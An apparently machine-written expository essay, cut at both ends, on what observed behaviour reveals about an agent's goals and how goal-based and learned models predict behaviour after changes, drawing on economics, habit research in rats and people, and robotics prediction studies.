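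The medical AI has no context to go on, so both denominators equal 1. With $Z$ fixed at 1, the average outcome is between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1 and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If there is no context and $z$ occurs in the same share $p$ of cases under both decisions, the inequality holds only if $p \times (1 + \text{gap}) > 1$, where the gap is the difference in average utility between the decisions when $Z = z$. The gap can't exceed 1, so the level that the intervention imposes must already occur in more than half of cases. Here it occurs in 40 percent, so the ranges would have overlapped whatever the results for patients with $Z = 1$ were.

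The theorem assumes that the AI is right about what each decision does in the familiar environment, which Bellot and colleagues call grounding. It also assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility according to its model and knows about the intervention, and that the observer can see the results of every decision and the AI's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Weaker assumptions widen the range of possible preferences. In the example, the AI could rate treatment 1 as much as 0.4 below treatment 0. That gap could reach 0.55 if the AI's beliefs are only approximately right, by one measure of closeness, or 0.64 if the AI pursues a stand-in for $Y$ that is sure to agree with $Y$ in only 90 percent of good outcomes. If the AI is told that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, an observer can't infer anything about its choice from the data.

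Beliefs about counterfactuals are even harder to infer. An observer might want to know whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. The AI's behavior is always consistent with a range of expected differences that has width 1 and includes zero. So behavior alone can never show that the AI regards its decision as unfair by this standard.

These bounds allow for every logically possible internal model, including very strange ones. An observer can narrow them by knowing something about how the agent thinks the world works, or by watching it in several environments. The assumption of grounding is a bigger worry for people, since someone who rarely takes the tunnel may be wrong about it. The ambiguity certainly applies to people too. Suppose the commuter has noticed that the bridge is slow whenever a warning sign is lit, and the city announces that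 it will leave the sign on all week as a test. She will ignore the sign if she thinks it only reports traffic, but avoid the bridge if she thinks the sign makes other drivers brake.

### Questions that don't depend on the aims

We can predict what someone will do without knowing their aims if every reward function in the feasible set leads to the same prediction. For example, a commuter might take the bridge on 80 percent of mornings, the tunnel on 15 percent and a ferry on 5 percent. If the bridge closes, softmax choice predicts that she will take the tunnel on 75 percent of mornings and the ferry on 25 percent, whatever her reasons for preferring the tunnel, because the odds between those two stay at 3 to 1.

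Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which questions have this property. Dynamic discrete choice models are economists' version of the goal-based model. Each is a Markov decision process in which random shocks to each option's payoff make choices partly unpredictable. With $A$ actions and $X$ states there are $AX$ payoffs to find, but the choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the data supply only $(A-1)X$ independent probabilities. That leaves $X$ payoffs free, even if the modeler knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks.

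Economists usually settle what behavior leaves undecided by assuming that some payoffs are zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the consequences with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. The firm pays an entry cost to enter and a fixed cost each period it stays, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. They fitted the firm's choices twice, first assuming that the scrap value was zero and then assuming that the fixed cost was zero. The last three columns give the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

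| Model | Entry cost | Scrap value | Fixed cost | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.9 | Subsidy of 10% of the entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Scrap value assumed zero | −0.5 | 0 | 6 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Fixed cost assumed zero | 113.5 | 120 | 0 | 73.0% | 80.3% | 99.8% |

All three models fit the data perfectly and predict the same effect for the subsidy of 0.9. The ten percent subsidy is worth the same amount to the real firm, but the fitted models' predictions for it are badly wrong. A firm that expects no scrap value has less reason to enter, so the entry cost in the second model has to be negative to explain the observed entries. A ten percent subsidy on a negative cost acts as a tax, so the predicted effect has the wrong sign. In the third model, the costs are so inflated that the subsidy makes it profitable to enter and leave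 repeatedly.

The table below sorts the main kinds of change according to their results.

| Change | Do past choices determine the new behavior? |
|---|---|
| Adding an amount, known in advance, to any payoff | Yes |
| Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number | Yes |
| Removing an option and leaving everything else alone | Yes |
| Changing one option's payoff by a percentage | Generally no |
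| Giving one group another group's payoffs for some options only | No |
| Adding an option | Only if its payoff and its effects on later states are suitable combinations of those of existing options |
| Changing the dynamics | Generally no, without further assumptions about payoffs |

The modeler has to know the toll in units of payoff. Knowing that it is eight dollars isn't enough unless the commuter's record shows how she trades money against something else. The slow bridge has the same problem, because the modeler knows that it adds ten minutes but not how much that changes her payoff, $10w$. One-shot choices like hers avoid some of the difficulties in the table. As Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out, when choices don't affect later situations, a change in the dynamics doesn't by itself make the answer ambiguous.

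Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can change whether observed behavior settles a question about a new situation. If the modeler already knows how the firm's operating profit varies with demand, the firm's past choices determine how it would respond to a different pattern of demand, whatever its entry cost and scrap value. All three models of the firm then give the same prediction again.

The distinction also matters with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues modeled whether American landowners plant crops on a field each year. One version of the model set the switching costs of leaving land out of crops to zero, as an earlier study had. The other used land resale prices as evidence of what fields in different conditions were worth, and its results were inconsistent with zero costs. The two versions predict exactly the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop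 returns, but they predict changes in opposite directions when replanting becomes more expensive, as it would under a fertilizer tax.

When past choices don't settle a question, a modeler can report the range of answers that fit them, such as the range from 0.10 to 0.90 for the slow bridge. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to calculate such ranges under mild assumptions, such as that costs are positive. They apply the method to a 2007 study of subsidies for exporters, which found that subsidizing export revenue gave the best return and subsidizing the cost of starting to export gave the worst. That ranking still holds under weaker assumptions, but only if what a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in all circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidizing the cost of starting could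 be best. A range can therefore be more useful than a single figure, because it shows which assumption the policy advice depends on.

### Uncertain policies and planners

The ambiguity remains even when a model doesn't include goals. A policy trained to imitate observed behavior can make the same mistake as the neighbor who predicted the commuter's route from her early departures and was wrong once her employer changed everyone's hours.

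Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this problem causal confusion in their 2019 paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They illustrate it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light may learn to brake when it is on, which matches the recordings well but is useless on the road. They reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's input. The policies then performed worse, even though they predicted the expert's recorded actions well. To fix this, they trained policies for many possible sets of causes, then found the right set by letting the policy act or by asking the expert about a few situations. Both methods add evidence that the original recordings don't contain.

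The source of the evidence still matters more than the amount. A 2026 experiment by Villin and colleagues did not look at causal confusion specifically, but it compared a policy trained for robustness across environments with one cloned in a single environment. The first policy lost a third as much reward as the second when the training environments were equally different, but it lost more when they differed unevenly. Varied data can therefore help a policy, but they don't guarantee that it has learned the right causes.

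The planner is uncertain as well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) showed that any behavior fits many pairings of a planner with a reward function, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't reliably pick out the right one. Some of these pairings give the same forecast. A commuter who wants long drives and is consistently bad at getting what she wants would behave just like one who wants short drives and plans well, and would also take the tunnel on slow mornings. But a planner that repeats the familiar turn regardless of what she wants fits her 100 mornings with any reward function, and it predicts a 0.90 probability that she takes the slow bridge. To choose between that planner and one that replans, a modeler needs to know what people do after their circumstances change.

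## When people and animals replan and when they repeat

Since about 1930, psychologists have tested whether animals and people replan after a change or repeat what they did before. Once an animal or person has learned a routine, the experimenter changes one thing and watches the subject's first choices, before the subject has had time to learn a new routine from experience.

### Mazes and levers

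Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published two such studies of rats in 1930. One was about latent learning, which doesn't show until the animal has a reason to use it. Rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food, then found some at the end on the eleventh day. By the next day, they made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there from the start. This is hard to explain with stored values, because ten days without rewards would have left every turn with the same value, and a single meal would reveal little about which earlier turns were wrong.

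In the other study, rats learned a short, a medium and a long path to food. The researchers then blocked the final stretch that the short and medium paths shared. After meeting the block on the short path and turning back, most rats took the long path, even though they normally preferred the medium one. They had apparently worked out that the block closed both shorter paths. So the rats seemed able to adjust to a change in dynamics as well as to a change in rewards.

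Adams and Dickinson developed a more exact test, outcome devaluation, in 1981. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill in its home cage or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, they return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

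This is an interventional test. Let the rat's pressing depend on the sight of the lever, $C$, the current value of the pellets, $V$, and random noise, $U$:

$$A \leftarrow f(C, V, U).$$

During training the rat always wants the pellets, so its behavior can't show whether $V$ has any effect. The experimenter then carries out $do(V = \text{low})$ without changing the lever. The rat has never received a pellet it disliked after pressing the lever, and it can't during the test because no pellets come. If it presses less than a rat that still wants the pellets, it must have combined its knowledge that the lever produces pellets with its new dislike of them. A stored-value learner would press as much as before.

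Moderately trained rats pressed less for the devalued food, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. In Adams's 1982 experiments, for example, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, while rats that had earned 500 did not. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) gives the usual explanation, that practice strengthens the link between the lever and the press until it outweighs the rat's knowledge of what pressing produces. But de Wit and colleagues point out that an animal or person will also persist if planning has become weak, so persistence alone doesn't show that a habit has become strong.

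### A task that detects both

Devaluation tests each subject only once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that repeats the test on every trial. Seventeen people made about 200 pairs of choices each. The first choice was between two symbols. Each symbol usually led to its own colored screen, but 30 percent of the time it led to the other symbol's screen. On the second screen, people chose again and might win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so there was always something to learn.

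Rare transitions distinguish repetition from planning. Suppose symbol A leads to blue 70% of the time and to red 30% of the time, and symbol B does the reverse. Someone picks A, lands on red by chance, and wins. A stored-value learner becomes more likely to pick A again because A led to a win. A planner concludes that red is now more attractive and that B is the better way to get there. If the win raised the planner's value for red by 10 cents, it would raise the value of A by 3 cents and the value of B by 7.

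People used both stored values and planning. Winning made 14 of the 17 more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected if they used stored values. For 10 of the 17, the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as expected if they planned. Seven showed both effects. In a model that mixed the two, the median weight was 61 percent on stored values and 39 percent on planning. People also tended to repeat their last choice whether or not they had won.

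Those weights don't carry over directly to other decisions. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out that planning brought little benefit in the original task, and that a newer version rewards it more. The mixture also varies between groups. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), which studied people with alcohol use disorder, the effect used as a sign of planning was about twice as large as the simple effect of winning.

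### Changed rewards and changed connections

There is a shortcut that passes both the devaluation test and the two-step task without planning each step. A person could store where each starting point usually leads, and separately store how good each of those places is. Researchers call the first of these stores the successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) defines it as

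$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')\,\Big|\,s_0 = s\Big].$$

$M(s,s')$ is the number of times the person expects to be in state $s'$ after starting in $s$ and behaving as usual, with later visits counting for less. If $R(s')$ is the reward in each state, the value of a starting point is

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

A change in the rewards $R$ changes every value immediately. But a change in how states are connected makes $M$ wrong, and the person has to travel from the starting point again to correct it. So the successor representation predicts that people will adapt more readily to new rewards than to new connections.

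*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes a task that tests this prediction. People learn two sequences of three pictures. Suppose picture 1 leads to picture 3 and then to picture 5, which is worth 10 points, while picture 2 leads to picture 4 and then to picture 6, which is worth 1 point. People then see only the second half of each sequence, starting from pictures 3 and 4, after something has changed. In one condition the rewards are swapped, so picture 5 is worth 1 point and picture 6 is worth 10. In another the connections are swapped, so picture 3 leads to picture 6 and picture 4 leads to picture 5. Either way, picture 1 now leads to only 1 point. The table shows the value each method would give picture 1.

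| Method | After the rewards change places | After the connections change places |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 10 | 10 |
| Successor representation | 1 | 10 |
| Full replanning | 1 | 1 |

When 58 people played 20 such games each, their preferences between the starting pictures changed more after the rewards changed than after the connections changed. Their preferences still changed much more after the connections changed than in control games where nothing changed, and they took longer to answer. These results fit a mixture of the successor representation and slower, full replanning.

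An experiment in which 88 people chose their way through the rooms of a castle provides evidence against the explanation that people simply find new connections harder to learn than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) simulates this explanation with a planner that learns rewards three times as fast as connections. In one condition of the castle experiment, all the connections stayed the same, but a large new reward changed which door was best in a middle room. The successor representation predicts that people will have trouble here too, because it stores where they went under their old choices. The odds that people switched their first choice were about half what they were after an ordinary change in rewards, and about the same as after a change in connections.

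The successor representation can also account for Tolman's latent learning, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models it this way. The rats that avoided the blocked stretch needed more than a successor representation, because the block changed where the paths led.

The kind of change therefore matters for forecasting, even when people know about it. A commuter who relied on the successor representation would respond at once to news of a toll on the bridge. But if a new one-way system sent bridge traffic out on the wrong side of town, she might have to drive the route before changing her choice.

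### Trying to train habits in people

If practice turns planning into habit in rats, it should do the same in people, but by 2018 only one experiment had shown this. Its 31 participants pressed keys for snacks, and those who trained for three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who trained for one. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce the same effect and failed each time.

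| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue |
| Press keys for M&M's and Fritos | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses |
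| Press keys for M&M's and popcorn | 51 | 1 day, 16 blocks | 3 days, 96 blocks |

In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told participants that they would get no more shocks there. People cut their responses to that wrist's warning signal by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the wrist that was still connected. The amount of training made no clear difference to these reductions, and more training didn't reliably produce habits in any of the other four experiments, including the two snack experiments, which followed the original study closely.

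One possible reason is that the human tests make the change very obvious. Unlike rats, participants in the first three experiments received explicit instructions about the change. De Wit and colleagues suggest that such instructions may encourage planning strongly enough to hide the effects of practice. In the snack experiments, people instead ate until they wanted no more, but those experiments found no effect of practice either.

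Later work has mostly confirmed the difficulty. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that replaced snacks with money, because researchers can't make people eat and some people are embarrassed to overeat. The experiment again found no effect of longer training. The paper argues that the apparent habits in the snack experiments came from devaluation that didn't work properly, since people who still want the snack have a good reason to keep pressing.

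One exception is *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), which used a game on people's own phones and found that longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had practiced more and earned more rewards, were more likely to keep adjusting to the outcome, so the number of repetitions alone doesn't predict habit well. Another exception, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), produced inflexible responses in about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude roughly half the participants in one version and 30 percent in another.

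### Half a second to answer

People may form habits in these experiments and then override them before they act. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this by limiting the time people had to respond. They trained 22 people to press the right key for each of four unfamiliar symbols, with 4,000 trials over four days, then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people needed about 44 trials to master the new rule, compared with 40 when they had barely practiced the old one, so by this measure four days of practice had produced no habit.

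Next, participants had to press a key exactly on the last of four tones, and the symbol appeared anywhere from 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone. When they had about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they made the old responses again. In the first 300 milliseconds in which accurate answers were possible, old responses were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

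Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a race. The habitual response is ready at time $T_A$ and the planned response, usually later, at time $T_B$. The planned response replaces the habitual one when it arrives, so, leaving aside guesses and lapses, a person who must act at time $t$ gives the old response with probability

$$P(\text{old response}) = P(T_A < t)\,P(T_B > t).$$

More practice makes $T_A$ earlier, which widens the window in which a habit shows. This race model described the choices of 17 of the 22 people better than a model without habits. After minimal practice, the model without habits did better for 21 of the 22.

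Time pressure doesn't have the same effect in every test. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026), Rafei, Suddell and colleagues gave two groups the same six days of training, 1,440 trials per person. One group of 28 then had to switch keys for some cues, as in Hardwick's experiment, while the other group of 29 had to stop responding to cues whose outcomes had lost their value. The researchers scored habit on an index that allows for how readily people respond in general. With more preparation time, the index fell from 0.50 to 0.10 in the switching group, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 in the stopping group. Even with the least time to prepare, the stopping group held back about 83 percent of their responses to the devalued cues.

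Some of the remaining errors in that group may reflect forgetting. Participants correctly matched cues to outcomes 93 percent of the time before training, but 79 percent a week later. Those who remembered the outcomes less well tended to distinguish less between valuable and devalued ones. Someone who plans with a mistaken belief about an action's outcome can look like someone acting from habit.

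The commuter is more like the people who had to switch, since she has to turn one way or the other at her junction. But even when she is ten minutes late, she usually sees the junction coming for several seconds, much longer than the half-second window in which the old responses appeared. Distraction is a more likely cause of a slip than lateness, because if she is thinking about something else, she may not begin to plan until she is already turning.

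### Commuters, gyms and hospital sinks

In February 2014, a 48-hour strike on the London Underground created something close to an experiment on commuters. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) analyzed it in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*. Their 2015 working paper reports that the strike closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of that time. They used travel-card records to follow 18,113 people who commuted every working day, and compared those who had to change their journeys with those who didn't.

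Most people went back to their old routes after the strike, but some did not. Among 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same trip on all ten working days before the strike, those who changed their journeys during it were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be making a different trip a week after service resumed. This comparison may overstate the effect, because people who change routes during a strike may be more likely to vary their trips anyway. The difference between people whose usual stations closed and everyone else was 2.6 points. That figure is probably too low, since the records don't show which commuters had to avoid a closed station where they normally changed trains.

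The new routes had been available all along and were somewhat faster. Trips became about 20 seconds shorter relative to the comparison group, averaged over everyone who had changed journeys, including those who went back. If the whole gain went to the 5 percent or so who switched permanently, they saved roughly six minutes each way.

Larcom and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor information, though it looks like habit. The Underground map distorts distances, and commuters who lived or worked where it is most misleading were generally more likely to change their routes permanently. A goal-based model can account for this by giving commuters wrong beliefs about travel times. Explaining why they hadn't tried other routes is harder. The researchers calculate that not experimenting would be rational only if trying the most promising alternative for one day cost a commuter more than £380.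 A modeler who assumed that these commuters knew their options would wrongly infer that they preferred slower journeys.

Larger datasets show how long routines take to form. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and 40 million of handwashing by hospital workers. They counted a habit as formed once context predicted a person's behavior about as well as it ever would. This typically took months for gym attendance and weeks for handwashing. The more predictable gymgoers also responded less to a program that encouraged extra visits. That would be expected if they were acting from habit, but people who already go regularly also have less room to increase their visits.

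A model of habit may add little to forecasts of ordinary days. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* (2022) used data from two field studies to predict whether people would brush their teeth the next day. A model that calculated the strength of each person's habit did no better than simple summaries of how often they had brushed before. An explicit model of habit would help more if the person moved house or changed shifts, because past frequency might then stop predicting behavior well.

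### Which to expect after a change

Stable cues make repetition more likely. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence that places, times of day and preceding actions can trigger habits even when no goal is active. In *Habits, Quick and Easy* (2019), people reported that a behavior felt more automatic when they did it often and in a stable setting. *Time to Form a Habit* (2024), a review of health behavior, cites a study in which people who stretched in the morning formed stronger habits than those who stretched in the evening. The commuter's drive has such cues, since she leaves at the same hour and reaches the same junction by the same streets.

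In rats, extensive training was enough to make behavior insensitive to its outcome. Practice clearly makes the old response faster in people, but they can usually override it when they know something has changed and have a second to think. So a forecaster should not assume that the commuter will keep taking a slow bridge just because she has taken it hundreds of times.

Whether the commuter notices the change probably matters more. Nearly all the laboratory participants who adjusted well had just heard, or felt for themselves, that an outcome had lost its value. Many London commuters didn't look for faster routes until the strike closed their stations, though they could have done so on any morning. A ten-minute delay on the bridge is easy to notice, so the commuter has a reason to reconsider after her first slow crossing. If the tunnel became five minutes faster instead, she might never find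 out, because nothing on her usual route would look different.

The direct evidence on stakes is weaker. Planning earned people little in the original two-step task, so they may plan more when it earns them more. But some London commuters didn't look for another route even though one would have saved them several minutes a day. High stakes can encourage replanning only if people suspect they have something to gain.

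## Tests in driving and simulated worlds

Experiments on habit show when people replan, but not which kind of model predicts their behavior better. The most direct comparisons come from robotics, because a robot that moves among people has to predict where they will go. Researchers fit a goal-based model and a neural network to the same behavior, then change either the road or the driver and compare the models' predictions. The results depend heavily on which of the two they change.

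### Walkers and drivers

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, assumed that people walk efficiently toward their destinations. Their method learns from recorded walks how strongly people avoid various features of their surroundings, then solves a Markov decision process to find how likely each path is. If somebody moves the furniture, the method can predict new paths without relearning what people avoid. Carnegie Mellon University, where the project was based, reports that the predictions beat the usual linear models and adapt to new places with little or no new data. Linear models are a weak baseline, though. *Pedestrian Prediction by Planning using Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also points out that the method needs to know the possible destinations in advance.

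In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) ran a harder comparison of two predictors on recordings of real traffic. Each predicted the next 30 time steps of a car's motion from the previous 10. One was a neural network that went directly from the scene and recent motion to a future path, which is a form of behavioral cloning. The other was a goal-based model that used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much drivers care about speed, smoothness, following the traffic and keeping their distance from other cars, then searched for the path that best served those aims.

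In the first experiment, every car in the training data left a roundabout by the same exit, but the test included cars using every exit. In the second, the researchers trained the predictors on all the exits and tested them on different maps. In the third, they trained the predictors on all the maps and added errors to the recorded positions at test time. The table gives the average distance in meters between the predicted and actual paths.

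| What changed | Network, before the change | Network, after | Goal-based model, before | Goal-based model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Errors in recorded positions | 0.36 | 7.09 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

The network was clearly better than the goal-based model in familiar conditions but much worse in all three new ones. At new exits, it sometimes predicted a sharp turn toward the one exit in its training data, or a path straight through an obstacle. The goal-based model's planner always kept cars on the road, but the model had other failures, such as following a route that was wrong in the map data, or producing unnatural motion because it lacked some feature that drivers care about.

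This is good evidence that drivers' preferences about speed and distance carry over from one piece of road to another, but much weaker evidence about the commuter. Sun and colleagues gave both predictors each car's route, including its exit, so neither had to infer where the driver wanted to go. A similar test on the commuter would compare forecasts of how she steers through the tunnel once she has chosen it. The exits were also new only to the models, and the drivers may have used them every day. A driver acting from habit stays on the road just as a planning driver does, so the experiment can't show whether people replan when their own circumstances change.

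Sun and colleagues describe both of their predictors as very basic, and newer networks seem to cope better with new roads. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) divided about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data so that the test had different road layouts from training. The average errors of four networks rose by 10 to 26 percent, compared with a more than fivefold rise in the roundabout experiment. The two tests are not equally hard, because the newer one counts only the best of six predicted paths and its unfamiliar layouts were mostly simple, straight roads. The newer test also didn't include a goal-based planner, so it doesn't show whether one would still have an advantage.

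Another of their tests is closer to an intervention. The researchers took the most crowded scenes and deleted the road users that human annotators had marked as having no influence on a particular vehicle. The vehicle should behave the same way without them, but the four networks' errors were 23 to 35 percent higher than in ordinary scenes. Any extra difficulty of crowded scenes probably explains only part of the increase, because a simple network that never receives data about other road users did just 6 percent worse. The four networks had apparently come to depend on road users who didn't matter, much as the cloned policy depends on the dashboard light when it brakes.

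### Switching between predictors

Since the network was better in familiar conditions and the planner in new ones, Sun and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by using the network until something suggests that its prediction is wrong. They tested four ways of deciding when to switch:

- Train five copies of the network from different random starting points, and switch when their predictions disagree.
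- Train a second network to tell real driving histories from artificial ones, and switch when a car's recent motion doesn't look like the training data.
- Train a classifier on the network's own successes and failures, and switch when a predicted path looks like a failure.
- Watch what the driver does next, and switch if the network had made it seem too unlikely.

The table shows each combination's error in meters after each change. Sun and colleagues did not report results for the second method on new maps.

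| How to decide | New exits | New maps | Errors in recorded positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five networks | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| Resemblance to the training data | 0.91 | – | 1.46 |
| Classifier of bad predictions | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Watching the driver for 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Watching the driver for 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Disagreement among the five networks was a poor signal because they often made the same mistake. Watching the driver for 30 steps gave the lowest errors, but by then the stretch the robot was supposed to predict was over. The classifier did best among the methods that work in advance. It even beat the goal-based model alone on new exits and new maps, so the network must still have given better forecasts for some cars there.

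The classifier was trained only on familiar roads, but the network made some mistakes there too, so the classifier could learn the signs of a mistake, such as a path that leaves the road or ignores a stop sign. It can't catch a wrong prediction that looks plausible. That would be a serious problem in forecasting the commuter's route, because "she takes the bridge" looks plausible whether the bridge takes 20 minutes or 30.

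Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, later trained a similar selector on one driving dataset and tested it on another. The selector learned from pairs of predictions, labeled by which was closer to the truth. One prediction in each pair came from the network at some stage of its training, and the other came from a simple rule that a car keeps its current speed and direction. The rule beat the network in many scenes, and the combination did better than either predictor alone.

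That rule includes no goals, so the goal-based model may have been stable in the earlier experiments partly because it was simple and had strong built-in assumptions, whatever those assumptions were. To separate this effect from the effect of modeling goals, researchers would have to compare a planner with an equally simple rule on the same new roads.

Researchers are still looking for better signals. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests one on changes in city, weather and time of day, and on maneuvers that the researchers had removed from the training data, such as left turns.

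### Accurate and useful predictions

A prediction is accurate if it is close to what the person does, and useful if it leads to a good decision. A more accurate prediction can be less useful. Suppose a city should open an extra tunnel lane if more than 30 percent of bridge drivers will switch to the tunnel, and 35 percent will. The city would make the right decision with a forecast of 80 percent and the wrong one with a forecast of 25 percent, even though 25 is much closer to 35.

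In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot car and a human driver on a three-lane road. Trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead of the robot, and the driver is behind it. The robot earns the most reward by moving into the left lane in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. A robot that doesn't predict that the driver will slow down waits for the driver to pass.

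The researchers compared a goal-based model of the driver with a neural network fitted to the driver's actions. Both started with data on the driver alone on the road. The robot merged in front of the driver from the beginning when it used the goal-based model. That model already gave some weight to avoiding collisions, so its planner predicted that the driver would brake. The network predicted almost no response, because its data contained no other car to respond to.

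The network didn't improve with additional data in which the robot cruised past at a steady speed, or with data the robot gathered while driving with the network's predictions. The robot never tried to merge in front of the driver, so the network had no data from which to learn how the driver would react to this intervention. The goal-based model made up for the missing data with an assumption about what drivers want. The network matched the goal-based model only when the researchers added data from a robot that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

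The goal-based model had an unfair advantage, however, because the simulated driver planned exactly as the model assumed and cared about the same features the model included. Swamy and colleagues therefore created eight other drivers who broke these assumptions. For example, one had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one panicked and stopped when another car came too close behind, and one drove aggressively to stay ahead of the robot. With enough data, the network caught up with the goal-based model in most of these cases but did not overtake it.

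The robot did better with the goal-based model because an error in the model's predictions offset a flaw in the robot's planner, not because the model predicted these drivers more accurately. For example, the model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than he did. The planner looked only a short way ahead, and over that period merging in front of an aggressive driver isn't worthwhile. The mistaken prediction made merging look worthwhile, so the robot merged, and over the whole drive it earned more reward than it would have by waiting. Swamy and colleagues warn that in another environment the same kind of error could make a shortsighted plan worse.

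The same problem affects their test of transfer, in which they fitted both models to the original driver and then used them with other drivers on the same road. The robot generally got more reward with the goal-based model, including with the aggressive driver and the one with blind spots. But several of the new drivers were simply slower, which makes merging in front of them easier. A model that always predicts room to merge will do well with slow drivers even if it is wrong about why they leave room. The test measured the robot's reward, so it is better evidence that the predictions were useful than that they were accurate.

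Some tasks hardly test predictions. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind a driver and tried to get him to move out of its lane. The researchers replaced this task because most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

### Sensible behavior in a kitchen

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of models of human players in a cooking game. Two players share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. One kind of model was a policy cloned from games between two people. The other, a goal-based model, lists the tasks that need doing, chooses one and plans a path to it. The researchers also fitted this model's parameters to human games, including how often players pause and take a less direct path.

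They then tested both kinds of model in situations that are unusual in ordinary games but have an obvious right response, such as when a finished soup is sitting on a counter or the partner stops moving. The two kinds earned similar rewards in ordinary play, 71.8 for the cloned policies and 77.7 for the goal-based models, but behaved very differently in the unusual situations.

| Situation | Cloned policy succeeded | Goal-based model succeeded |
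|---|---|---|
| Unusual state of the kitchen | 21% | 81% |
| Unusual behavior by the partner | 45% | 74% |
| Unusual behavior that takes memory to recognize | 29% | 53% |

These scores measure how often each model acted sensibly, not how often it acted as a person would. Nobody put human players into the same situations and recorded their actions. A cloned policy that leaves the soup on the counter has almost certainly made a mistake, because its data contain few scenes like that. But people also overlook things, and a model that never did would pass this test while overestimating how sensibly people act.

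Knott and colleagues also trained robots to play by giving them these models as practice partners. Robots tended to do worse after practicing with goal-based partners than with cloned ones, even though the goal-based partners played more sensibly. The researchers suspect that the goal-based partners varied too much for the robots to learn from. A single goal-based partner did help robots deal with unusual kitchens, but so did starting practice games from positions that had come up in human games. Once the researchers did that, the goal-based partner made no further difference. As with the merging car, a human model's own performance didn't determine how much it helped a robot.

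### Behavior as short programs

These studies all compare goal-based models with neural networks, but a mechanistic model can also be a short set of rules. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe that much everyday behavior follows a script, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Their method, ROTE, represents each possible script as a computer program and works out which programs best explain what an agent has done.

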